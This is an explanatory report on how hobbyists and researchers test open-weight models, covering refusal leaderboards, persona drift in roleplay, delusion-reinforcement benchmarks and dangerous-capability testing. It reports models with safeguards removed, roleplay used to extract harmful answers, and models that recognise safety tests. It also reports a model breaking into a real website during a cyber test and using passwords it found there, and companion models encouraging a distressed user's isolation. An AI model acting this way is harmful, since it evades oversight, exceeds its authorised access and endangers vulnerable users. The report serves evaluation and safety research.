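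This puzzled DontPlanToEnd, who didn't see where the uncertainty came from, since every model got the same questions and the settings made each model give nearly the same answers every time. AphidHf replied that if the author had written different questions on the same subjects, some models would have scored differently, and the statistics estimate by how much. AphidHf was right, because fixed settings remove almost all the randomness in a model's answers, but the scores still depend on which questions the author happened to write.

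The way the author picked the 11 questions was another problem. When Hampetiudo asked for a combined score in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*, the reply was that the willingness questions were the ones that ranked willingness best. If the author judged that from models already on the leaderboard, the questions would separate those models more cleanly than new ones.

The leaderboard was still running in mid-2026, when users were asking for tests of a new Qwen release and a version of a Google model with its safeguards removed.

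### A refusal test, step by step

Both leaderboards automate a test that a hobbyist can run in an evening. The tester picks some prompts, collects a model's answers, decides which ones are refusals and reports the refusal rate.

The first thing that can go wrong in a test is the choice of prompts. Most hobbyists borrow a public set, and professionals do too. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming and found that the most reused set was AdvBench, which contains 520 harmful requests in English. Because developers can train their models on a public set, Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, keeps some of its prompts private.

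The mix of topics in a prompt set also affects the result. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave open-weight models 876 harmful prompts, 112 of which concerned copyright. The models fully answered the copyright prompts 45.9% of the time, more than any other category. A hobbyist who left these prompts out would make the same models look stricter.

A model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen asked every question 20 times, at four temperatures, and graded each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the questions got different grades on different attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's grade matched the majority grade 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. Someone who asks once and posts a screenshot may therefore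 be showing an answer the model doesn't usually give.

Other settings can affect results more than chance does. Many chat programs add a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's first message. DontPlanToEnd had been testing models with an instruction to answer everything, but considered dropping it because the leaderboard was supposed to measure the model, not the instruction. Whether the model reasons before answering also matters. On SpeechMap, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning and 62.6% without it.

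Many hobbyists test quantized (compressed) copies of models, and they have no general way to correct for quantization's effect on the results. In *Measurement Artifacts*, the average rate of needless refusals hardly changed at 4 bits, going from 18.6% to 19.1%. But one tiny Qwen model refused 22.4 percentage points more of the safe prompts after quantization, and a slightly larger one refused 15.2 points fewer. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found a drop of 6.4 points in another Qwen model, which could be due to chance, and almost no change in a Llama model of similar size.

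A nearly unchanged refusal rate can also hide changes in which prompts a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the models' KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far, instead of their weights. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, but the model answered 15% of the prompts it had previously refused, so it must also have refused many it had previously answered. At 2 bits, the share of harmful prompts that Google's Gemma 2 9B refused fell from 99.0% to 8.1%, although with that much compression the model may be producing gibberish.

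The simplest way to classify the answers is to search for stock refusal phrases, as Lin and colleagues did. This method misses refusals that politely change the subject. It also counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with one and then supplies everything the user asked for, which the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* calls "hedged compliance". Searching for harmful words instead can be worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a scoring system that gives a firm refusal 30 points for harm because it contains words like "illegal", but gives zero to a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words.

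An AI judge reads the whole reply, so it can catch evasions, but it also makes errors. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on a defence against safeguard removal, compared a judge with a keyword search on 500 harmful prompts. The two methods agreed on 88% of the answers from one model but only 65% from another. For the first model, the judge was wrong in 37 of the roughly 60 disagreements. In one, it recorded a refusal even though the reply gave steps for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that AI judges overrate the harm in replies that agree to help but provide nothing of substance.

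Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader matters. They ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had given to jailbreak prompts, and one of the researchers labelled all the answers by hand. By the human labels, 4.2% of the attempts on Llama 2 and 5.0% of those on Llama 3 had succeeded. The graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader made Llama 2 look clearly weaker, while another made Llama 3 look weaker, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. (The human labels came from a single person, so they aren't the last word either.)

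Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. When asked to write fake news, one model produced a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A keyword search counts that as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse, but hardly anyone would call it dangerous. Professionals often leave the definition of harm unresolved. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own.

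The reported success rate depends on which scores the tester counts as successes. One of the judges in the comparison scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting every answer that scored 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only those that scored 5 gave 1.3% from the same judgements. A single rate also doesn't show whether a model has lost its safeguards or only stopped refusing harmless questions. A leaderboard that measures only willingness would rank a model that answered everything first. Scale Labs therefore publishes two scores, one for harmful answers and one for needless refusals, and a good model scores low on both.

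### No refusals in 400 prompts

Suppose a hobbyist gives an uncensored model 400 harmful prompts and gets no refusals. The model's true refusal rate could still be above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing no refusals in 400 independent prompts is (1 − r)^400, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.75%. A higher rate would have produced at least one refusal more than 95% of the time, so 0.75% is a 95% upper bound on the refusal rate. For any large test with no refusals, dividing three by the number of prompts gives approximately the same bound, in this case 3/400 = 0.75%.

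If a model refuses none of 11 prompts, the exact upper bound on its refusal rate is 24%. A model that refuses nearly a quarter of such requests would still answer all 11 about one time in twenty.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the hobbyist wrote 40 requests and reworded each one ten times, the 400 results may carry little more information than 40 would, and the bound could be as high as 7.5%. It also assumes perfect grading. If the keyword search catches only half of the refusals, the bound doubles to 1.5%.

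The result of a refusal test applies only to prompts similar to the ones tested. HarmBench, a public test of refusals, has 400 items in the version that Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes, covering subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. A model that answered all 400 might still refuse requests in Portuguese, or requests that come fifty messages into a conversation. Results reported under the name HarmBench can also come from different procedures, because that version sends each request directly, while the original wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different grader.

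The 0.75% also has no bearing on whether the answers were correct, which takes a different kind of test to measure.

### Where informal testing is strong, and where it isn't

Speed is an obvious advantage of hobbyist tests. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, published its first evaluation of language models in July 2026, fifteen months after SpeechMap's launch. SpeechMap had covered 269 models by then. The Board's evaluation, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), tested some of the most widely used models from five developers and found them less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. But the Board also examined how far the models' answers reflect national laws against criticising leaders, whereas SpeechMap's scores show that a model refuses without explaining why.

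Hobbyists also test under conditions that a laboratory would struggle to reproduce. They run dozens of compressed formats on old graphics cards, laptops and rented servers. Quantization can make a model refuse more or less often, so the compressed copies people use need their own tests. Hobbyists keep using a model for months, and roleplayers hold conversations long enough to expose changes in a character that single prompts would miss.

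Outsiders can check the hobbyists' best work. SpeechMap publishes its data and code, and in *Speechmap collection* an outsider called PITTI published 2.07 million verdicts on 369,000 of the replies in that data, combining SpeechMap's original verdicts with those of five other AI models and some manual labels. SpeechMap cited this work when it explained why judges disagree. Few academic papers get that much scrutiny from a stranger. The UGI Leaderboard is harder to check because it keeps its questions private. AphidHf found the weakness in its willingness score by doing arithmetic on the published results, but couldn't check whether the questions were any good.

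Most informal tests are much less careful than either leaderboard. Hobbyists almost never preregister a test by writing down the prompts, settings and scoring rule before seeing any results. Someone can try three system prompts, get a dramatic answer from the third, and post only that one without intending to mislead anyone.

Chance results can also mislead a whole forum. Suppose twenty people each compare a new version of a model with the old one, there is no real difference, and each has a 5% chance of a convincing fluke. The chance that at least one person gets a fluke is 64%. Anyone who does has something to post, and the rest probably won't bother. Reddit's votes then push striking posts up the page, so "the new version refuses everything" will reach far more readers than "no change that I could measure".

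Hobbyists' tests are more reliable for large differences than for small ones. In one comparison by Wan and colleagues, the true difference was huge, and all eight graders got its direction right, although their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. So when a hobbyist reports on a forum that an altered model now answers nearly everything, the report is probably roughly right, however casual the test. But if a hobbyist reports that one model refuses 3% more often than another, the prompts, settings or grader could easily account for the whole difference.

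## What do roleplay communities learn about how models behave in character?

Roleplayers notice when a model playing a character, such as a pirate captain, starts to sound like an AI assistant hours into a conversation, and researchers have measured the same effect. But roleplayers want the model to stay in character, so they seldom report the harm that a convincing character can do.

### How character chat works

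A user starts by writing or downloading a character description, often called a card, that explains who the character is, how they talk and what is happening in the scene. A front end such as SillyTavern, the program that handles the screen and settings, sends the card to the model with the user's first message. The model stores nothing between replies, so the front end resends the card and the whole conversation at every turn, and the model continues the text.

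Suppose the character description is 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and each exchange adds 300. At first the description is most of what the model reads, but after 100 exchanges it is 500 tokens out of 30,500, or less than 2%. The rest is the conversation, so if the model slips out of character once, the slip becomes part of the text it continues. Once the conversation is too long for the model to read at one time, the front end usually drops the oldest messages.

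Users who dislike a reply can regenerate it to get a different one, or edit it themselves, so a finished chat contains only the replies they kept. Someone who regenerates most replies twice may sincerely describe a model as more consistent than it is.

### How much open-model use is roleplay?

The best figure for roleplay's share of open-weight model use comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming 15–20%. Closed models' share of all roleplay traffic fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year as users moved to open models.

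The 52% comes from a small sample. An automatic classifier sorted roughly 0.25% of prompts and responses, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. It used at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and the data on topics only start in May 2025. The roleplay category also included everything labelled as adult, even if no one was playing a character. Adult material was 15.4% of roleplay tokens, while role-playing games were nearly 60%. The adult share could be too low, because the classifier would miss explicit content that comes later in a chat that opens as an adventure.

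Token share also doesn't measure the share of people. In the example above, the front end sends the growing conversation 100 times, which adds up to about 1.5 million tokens for 30,000 tokens of new text. Programming requests on OpenRouter often exceed 20,000 tokens, so one long evening of roleplay would use as many tokens as 75 requests of that size.

OpenRouter's data covers only requests sent through its service, so it excludes local use. Roleplayers have reason to prefer the privacy of their own machines, but so do companies with confidential code, and nobody knows which group is larger.

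The 52% is probably also out of date. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that automated agents overtook humans on the platform in February 2026 and were using about seven times as many tokens by late September. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the agents' share a year earlier at 8%. Neither gives a new figure for roleplay, but its share has very likely dropped. The amount of roleplay may still have grown, because OpenRouter's total traffic in October was nearly 25 times January's. Even if humans used only a tenth of October's 790 trillion tokens, they used more than twice as many as humans and agents combined in January.

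### What users complain about

Roleplayers have their own terms for the ways a model spoils a scene. A tester could count how often each problem occurs, even though the complaints sound like matters of taste.

| What users say | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|
| It breaks character | The share of replies in which the model mentions being an AI or refuses in its own voice |
| It drifts back to the assistant's voice | How much closer its style and personality get, turn by turn, to those of the same model with no character |
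| It agrees with everything | How often it accepts a claim or plan that the character would dispute |
| It is relentlessly cheerful ("positivity bias") | How often a grim scene turns hopeful, or a villain turns kind, with no cause in the story |
| It repeats itself, or writes "slop" | The share of phrases that already appeared earlier in the chat, or that turn up in many unrelated chats |
| It speaks for the user | The share of replies that contain words or actions for the user's own character |

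Speaking for the user is the easiest of these to explain. The model is continuing a script with two speakers, and after the character's line, the most likely next line is the other speaker's. A simple program can detect most cases. Cheerfulness is much harder to measure because the judge has to decide where the story should have gone.

Users rarely count the failures they describe. In a short note on a Hugging Face page called *Favorite Models*, for example, one user compares three generations of Google's Gemma models and prefers both older ones to the newest, which they say follows system prompts less well and adds "tons of purple prose and repetitive slop". A character description is usually part of the system prompt, so this judgement covers two of the complaints in the table, loss of character and repetition. The user has clearly spent a lot of time with these models, but the note gives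 no prompts, settings or number of chats, so another person could not check it and Google could not do much with it.

The user could turn this complaint into usable evidence in an afternoon by writing 20 system prompts, each with a rule that is easy to check, running the same 50 messages through two generations of Gemma, and counting how often each model broke the rule. This would also show whether the newer model follows instructions badly from the start or only stops following them later, which is unclear from the note.

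### Do characters really fade?

Models drift out of character over long conversations, an effect researchers call persona drift. A persona is the character a model presents, whether the user assigned it or it is the model's default. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled roleplay session. They assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models, six of them open-weight. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds, which is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot logs, but ordinary for a keen roleplayer.

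The researchers used two kinds of conversation. In one, the messages were interview questions about the character's life and tastes, and in the other, ordinary requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from an empty history to the full dialogue, and put the same test questions to the model at each point. They also ran every conversation with no character assigned, to see how the model behaves by default.

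The characters gradually lost their style, background knowledge and consistency, and this happened faster when the messages were ordinary requests. On a standard personality questionnaire, the models' scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a character. This is what roleplayers mean when they complain about the assistant's voice coming back. Every conversation fitted within the amount of text the model could read, so the change didn't happen because the character description had dropped out.

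Refusals also changed over the conversation. At the start, a model playing a character was more likely than the plain model to comply with unsafe requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, it refused more of the unsafe requests until it behaved much like the plain model. In the interview conversations, it also refused more harmless requests. The fading of character that annoys roleplayers therefore restores some of the safeguards, and a fine-tuner who trains a model to hold a character for 300 turns may unintentionally prevent this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test any fine-tunes made for roleplay, so their results don't show how large that effect would be.

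Unlike in real roleplay, the researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, so nobody reacted when the character slipped. They also turned off the randomness that roleplayers rely on. An AI judge did most of the scoring, and its agreement with one of the researchers on 250 ratings was substantial but far from perfect (0.65, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance).

One proposed cause is "attention decay", in which the model gives less weight to the description at the top as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues proposed this explanation after finding significant drift within eight rounds in a 2024 experiment (cited in Leins, Haase and colleagues, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, 2026).

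If the description is losing influence, repeating it should help. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which four models played students with moderate or severe ADHD. Four AI judges scored the symptoms on a clinical rating scale after every four turns. Inserting the full description again cut the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a short reminder to stay in character cut it by 22–27%. No method stopped the drift completely, but the best one cut it by 87%. It used a second model to compare recent replies with the character's early behaviour and write a specific correction. The 87% figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the second model saw the scores on the same items that the researchers used to measure success.

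SillyTavern can insert a user's note about the character close to the newest message, where the model is more likely to follow it. People who run a model locally can also retrain it. Leins and colleagues mention a study in which training on consistency scores reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

Roleplayers may well have discovered persona drift before researchers did, since people had been roleplaying with models since at least 2023. But a tool for reinserting notes only shows that somebody wanted a remedy, and undated comments like those on *Favorite Models* can't establish who came first. A dated post that described the drift and included a transcript would settle it.

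### When the assistant is the character that slips

Roleplayers complain that models slip out of character and back into the assistant persona. In separate work, researchers have found that models also drift from the assistant persona into other characters in conversations where nobody asked for roleplay.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators introduced "persona vectors", a way to measure traits inside a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. The researchers collect the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while answering, from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting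 it weakens the trait. The vector can also show whether fine-tuning has made a model more prone to flattery, which would quantify the complaint that a model agrees with everything. Hobbyists could check their own fine-tunes this way before publishing them.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two research fellowships, applied a similar method to whole characters. The researchers had three open-weight models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, play 275 roles, with 1,200 replies for each role. They then subtracted the average activations for all the roles from the average for the default assistant. This gave them a direction along which they could place any reply. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards are near the other.

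Lu and colleagues used this to follow simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They moved well away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or pressed the model about its own consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but barely predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

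This helps to reconcile the two kinds of drift, because practical questions pull a model towards its assistant persona and intimate or philosophical ones pull it away. Consistent with this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded fastest when the user asked for everyday help. A model playing a pirate will probably drop the character if the user asks for a shortbread recipe, but it may stay in character if the user confides in the pirate.

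Playing a role also weakens safeguards. When Lu and colleagues instructed the models to play characters who would go along with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% when asked the same questions plainly. Distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52), and the choice of character mattered a great deal. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon did more harm.

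Lu and colleagues then tried to keep the models in the assistant character with "activation capping". The method replaces h, the model's activations at a given layer, with h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v, where v is the direction that points towards the assistant and τ is the minimum position along it. The added term is zero if the activations are already at or beyond the minimum, and otherwise moves them exactly to it. Applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Alibaba's Qwen model and 16 of the 80 in Meta's Llama, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

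Most roleplayers would hate a cap that keeps a model near the assistant, because it guards against the demon character but would presumably make the pirate less vivid too. In one example, Qwen still accepted an unethical role under the cap but steered the conversation towards legal alternatives. The cap works while the model is running, so people with a local copy would have to choose to install it.

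The study is also limited because AI models played the users, the three target models were well short of the best available, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Roleplay logs from willing users would be a good way to check the results, since they record real people and run far beyond 15 turns.

### Spiral-Bench

Sam Paech, an independent researcher who also runs the emotional intelligence test EQ-Bench, built *Spiral-Bench*, a public test of what happens when a model goes along with a user's strange ideas. One model plays a trusting and suggestible person, the tested model talks to it, and a third model labels the tested model's replies as protective or risky. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that the test consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each, with the open-weight model Kimi K2 playing the user.

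In 2025 results published by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points, while the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. The judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. These models are old now, but DeepSeek's low score still matters to anyone who kept a local copy of the model.

The persona that Kimi K2 plays strongly affects the ranking. Tim Hua wrote in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in his own tests. Spiral-Bench's user resembles an excitable amateur theorist, while Hua's simulated users showed signs of mental illness, so a model can evidently handle one kind of user and fail with the other. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each and found that all of them tended to go along with delusions. The problem was common in all three sets of tests, but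 the models that had it worst differed.

The software around a model also affects how it behaves. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, including Paech, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two OpenAI models. They tested each model through both the API, which programmers and automated tests use, and the ordinary ChatGPT website. Two research assistants graded every conversation. The researchers found large differences between the API and the website, so automated tests don't fully show what ordinary users experience. When they repeated the API runs two months later, some of the results had changed.

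A downloaded model doesn't change over time, which makes it easier to test. But people use it through SillyTavern and dozens of other programs, each with its own instructions and settings. A Spiral-Bench score for an open-weight model applies to only one of these setups, and people who roleplay with the model may see quite different behaviour.

### Did developers use any of this?

There is little public evidence that developers have acted on roleplay users' complaints. Aubakirova and colleagues write that developers have recognised the demand for roleplay and tailored their releases to it, for example by training on dialogue, but they don't trace any release to those complaints. Alibaba advertised role-playing as a strength of its Qwen3 models in 2025, which shows an interest in these users but not that anyone read their posts.

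The clearest example of contact between a developer and an independent tester is a question from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes*. McLaughlin was surprised that one of OpenAI's models had beaten Claude 4 Sonnet on Spiral-Bench, and he asked Paech why. Paech answered that Sonnet tended toward mystical stories and reinforced delusions. It is unknown whether OpenAI or Anthropic changed anything afterwards.

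Paech's tests have had more influence on research. Lu and colleagues used EQ-Bench as one of four tests to check that capping didn't damage a model, because they suspected it might weaken the model's social skills. SPIRALS, a Stanford project on the psychological effects of chatbots, lists a 2026 study of real chat logs that Paech co-authored. It probably helped that Paech publishes scores and a fixed procedure that other people can run, whereas most roleplayers publish opinions.

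The makers of roleplay fine-tunes read the same forums as their users, so they can respond to a complaint about repetition in the next version without going through a company. This feedback mostly leads to better fiction, because that is what users ask for.

### What immersion leaves out

Sometimes the same change can make a model's fiction better and its behaviour safer. Roleplayers dislike characters who agree with everything, and safety researchers object to the same tendency in models. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, reports that a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users 50% more often than humans did. Where an online community had unanimously judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. A roleplayer who complains that the villain gives in too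 easily may have found the same weakness. But roleplayers who want characters to argue with them may not want the model to criticise their own plans.

In other cases the two conflict directly. Kirgis and colleagues' graders gave a model credit for pushing back, calming the conversation, changing the subject or suggesting that the user get help. In a roleplay forum, a character who stops the scene to recommend a doctor has broken character, and users rate the model lower for it. If a fine-tuner collects those complaints and trains the model to stop doing this, users will report an improvement.

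Lu and colleagues give examples of what can happen when nothing interrupts the roleplay. In one simulated conversation, a user confided in Qwen about a trauma and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to stay with the user forever, encouraged the withdrawal, and missed what may have been a reference to suicide. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Both models stayed in the role of devoted companion, so they did well by a roleplayer's standards. When the researchers reran the conversations with capping, the models were still supportive but suggested contact with other people. A character can therefore be warm without being dangerous, and a good fine-tune might achieve this if somebody tested for it.

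Emotional dependence is hard for these communities to notice. A person who relies on a character for company is likely to call the model excellent, and the people around them, who might see a problem, don't review it. UNU cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 12% of American teenagers said they turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. That figure covers chatbots in general, and it is unknown how many of them use roleplay programs or local models.

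Private sessions make this worse, because nobody else can search a local chat for signs of crisis. SPIRALS partly gets around this by asking people who have had harmful experiences with chatbots to send in their transcripts, but it will mostly reach those who have recognised the harm and are willing to show a stranger what they wrote.

The other serious gap is sexual content involving minors. The abuse prompts that users created on Muah.AI show that some people seek it out, but none of the complaints in the table above would reveal that a model produces it. A model could stay in character, avoid repetition and never speak for the user while still writing such material. The OpenRouter data doesn't show how common it is either, because the adult category doesn't separate scenes between adults from scenes involving a child.

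Users also have strong reasons to keep quiet. In some countries, including Canada and Australia, written sexual material about children can be illegal, so a hobbyist who tested a model for it might be committing a crime and then describing that crime in the report. Someone who came across it by accident may fear being mistaken for someone who sought it out, and those who did seek it out don't want the model fixed.

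## Do hobbyists test for the dangers that worry risk assessors?

Hobbyists rarely test for the dangers that most worry developers and governments. Roleplayers overlook some harms because they enjoy the behaviour that causes them. For biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, the bigger obstacle is that a valid test requires skills, equipment or permission that few people have at home. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because many hobbyists know something about it.

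### Two different lists

A threat model describes who might cause which harm, by what means and with what resources. Current risk assessments of advanced AI concentrate on four dangers. The first two are that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The third is loss of control, in which an AI agent (a model that can run programs and carry out long tasks by itself) might act against its operators' wishes in ways they can't stop. The fourth is that a model might have hidden behaviour that ordinary testing doesn't reveal, which someone may have planted or which may have arisen by accident in training.

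| Danger in risk assessments | The closest thing hobbyists commonly test | What that test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Whether the model refuses a few questions about dangerous substances | Whether its answers are correct, and would help someone who couldn't have managed alone |
| Cyberattacks | Whether it writes good code, and whether it refuses to write malware | Whether it can find a flaw in real software and turn it into a working attack |
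| Loss of control | Whether an agent finishes a task, and whether a character stays in role | Whether an agent exceeds its instructions or evades monitoring |
| Hidden behaviour | Political censorship and odd answers | Behaviour that appears very rarely, or only after a particular trigger |

Much of what hobbyists test doesn't appear in the table. Prose style and memory for a plot matter little to a risk assessor, and compression matters mainly because it affects how many people can run a capable model.

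### Willing models and able models

The middle column of the table is mostly about willingness, and a model that never refuses may still lack the knowledge to help.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that model A attempts every harmful technical request and gets 2% of them right. Model B refuses three requests out of four but gets 40% of the rest right, so it gives working help 10% of the time, five times as often as model A. On a leaderboard based only on refusals, model B would look much safer. Model B's users could also ask again after a refusal, or download a version with the safeguards removed.

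Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after release, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out, so risk assessors usually assume that the model will comply with harmful requests. They want to know what it can do when it complies.

A model can match another at finding security flaws but lag behind it at exploiting them, as results for GLM-5.3 illustrate. The Chinese company Z.ai announced this model in August 2026 and later published its weights. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compare it with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has its cybersecurity safeguards removed and is available only to vetted organisations. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a separate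 timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

A model can match the best models at finding security flaws and still be well behind them at exploiting those flaws. A hobbyist who asked that model and a leading one to explain a security flaw might not notice any difference.

Some uploaders do advertise ability. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose page claims successful tests in producing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Another altered version has a claimed refusal rate of 7.5%, which is a claim about willingness. The malware claim is at least partly about ability, but a program that runs on its maker's computer may fail against a defended one, and simple malware was available long before language models.

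### What a valid test needs

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Specialists in the relevant biology | Security researchers who can judge an attack | People who can design a believable task and interpret an agent's actions | Network monitoring and statistics |
| Ground truth (how the tester knows the right answer) | Laboratory results or specialists' confidential answers | Whether the attack works on the target | A full record of what the agent did | Often unavailable, since only someone who planted the behaviour would know the trigger |
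| Computing power | Modest for questions, much more for retraining | High, for many long attempts | High, for long tasks repeated many times | Very high if the behaviour is rare |
| Isolation | Dangerous answers must stay confidential | No route to outside systems | No route to outside systems and no real passwords | A blocked network that records every attempted connection |
| Legal permission | Strict limits on dangerous organisms and materials | Consent from the target's owner | Consent from the owner of any real system within reach | Usually none for tests on one's own machine |

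Biology is the hardest of the four for an amateur to test. Anyone can run a public multiple-choice quiz on virology, and it does measure knowledge, but it barely measures the practical skill that laboratory work also requires. The best evidence would come from comparing how well people do that work with and without the model. Doing that with a dangerous organism would be reckless and, for almost everyone, illegal. Professionals use harmless substitutes and confidential questions. A hobbyist who gets a confident, detailed answer about a pathogen usually has no safe way to check it, and posting it for others to check could spread dangerous information.

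Cyber tests are easier to score, because an attack either works or it doesn't, but they still take a lot of expertise to build. According to Anthropic, researchers at two Californian universities, Arizona State University and a Max Planck institute in Germany made ExploitGym, a test of attack-writing, with contributions from staff at three AI companies. Interpreting the results can also take a specialist. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, said he and another expert had dismissed a plan of attack as too complex. Claude Mythos Preview then carried it out. Someone without their background would have seen that the attack worked, but probably wouldn't have realized it was remarkable.

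The tester must also stop the model from looking up the answers. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes how Z.ai did this for its 1,507 CyberGym tasks. Z.ai ran the agent in a sealed software container, deleted the code's change history, which could have revealed the fix, and allowed connections only to two sites needed for installing tools.

Even professionals get isolation wrong. OpenAI describes a test in which its models were supposed to attack a simulated network with no internet access, but a setup error left the internet connected. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used passwords it found there. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in another case, AISI deliberately gave models internet access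 and did not tell them to stay off it. According to Scientific American, AISI had no purpose-built system for monitoring that test as it ran.

A hobbyist who runs the same kind of experiment on a home network has less protection and no legal department. Most countries have laws against unauthorised access to computers, and it would be risky to be the first defendant to blame an AI agent.

Testing for loss of control is also difficult because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found this in several Chinese models, and that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of test awareness. Good behaviour in an obviously artificial scenario is therefore weak evidence of safety. A believable scenario takes time to build, and once its author publishes it, later models may train on it.

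### What experts found in modified open models

Developers and governments have tested what open models can do when someone deliberately makes them more dangerous. The best-known early example is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI removed the larger model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for "High" risk. It was a little better at biology than other open models, but only slightly advanced what open models could do.

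OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, which supported releasing the models. But the study's design was sound, because it tested the model's ability after removing its refusals and pushed it further than a typical hobbyist would. The reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss, and open models have improved greatly since.

Anthropic's September 2026 tests of GLM-5.3 were less reassuring. The company used 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal test of attacks on compiled programs (report quoted in Willison, 2026). GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, never succeeded. With only 100 tasks, the gap between 4% and 6% could easily be chance, so the change from the earlier models matters more.

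何 adds two other results from Anthropic's work. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and it complied with every harmful request in the tests once its safeguards were gone. Hobbyists could have found something close to the second result, but hardly any of them could have found the first. (Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it too had an interest in the result.)

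The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also tests Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months earlier. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months before GLM-5.2. Its results on safeguards and security were mixed.

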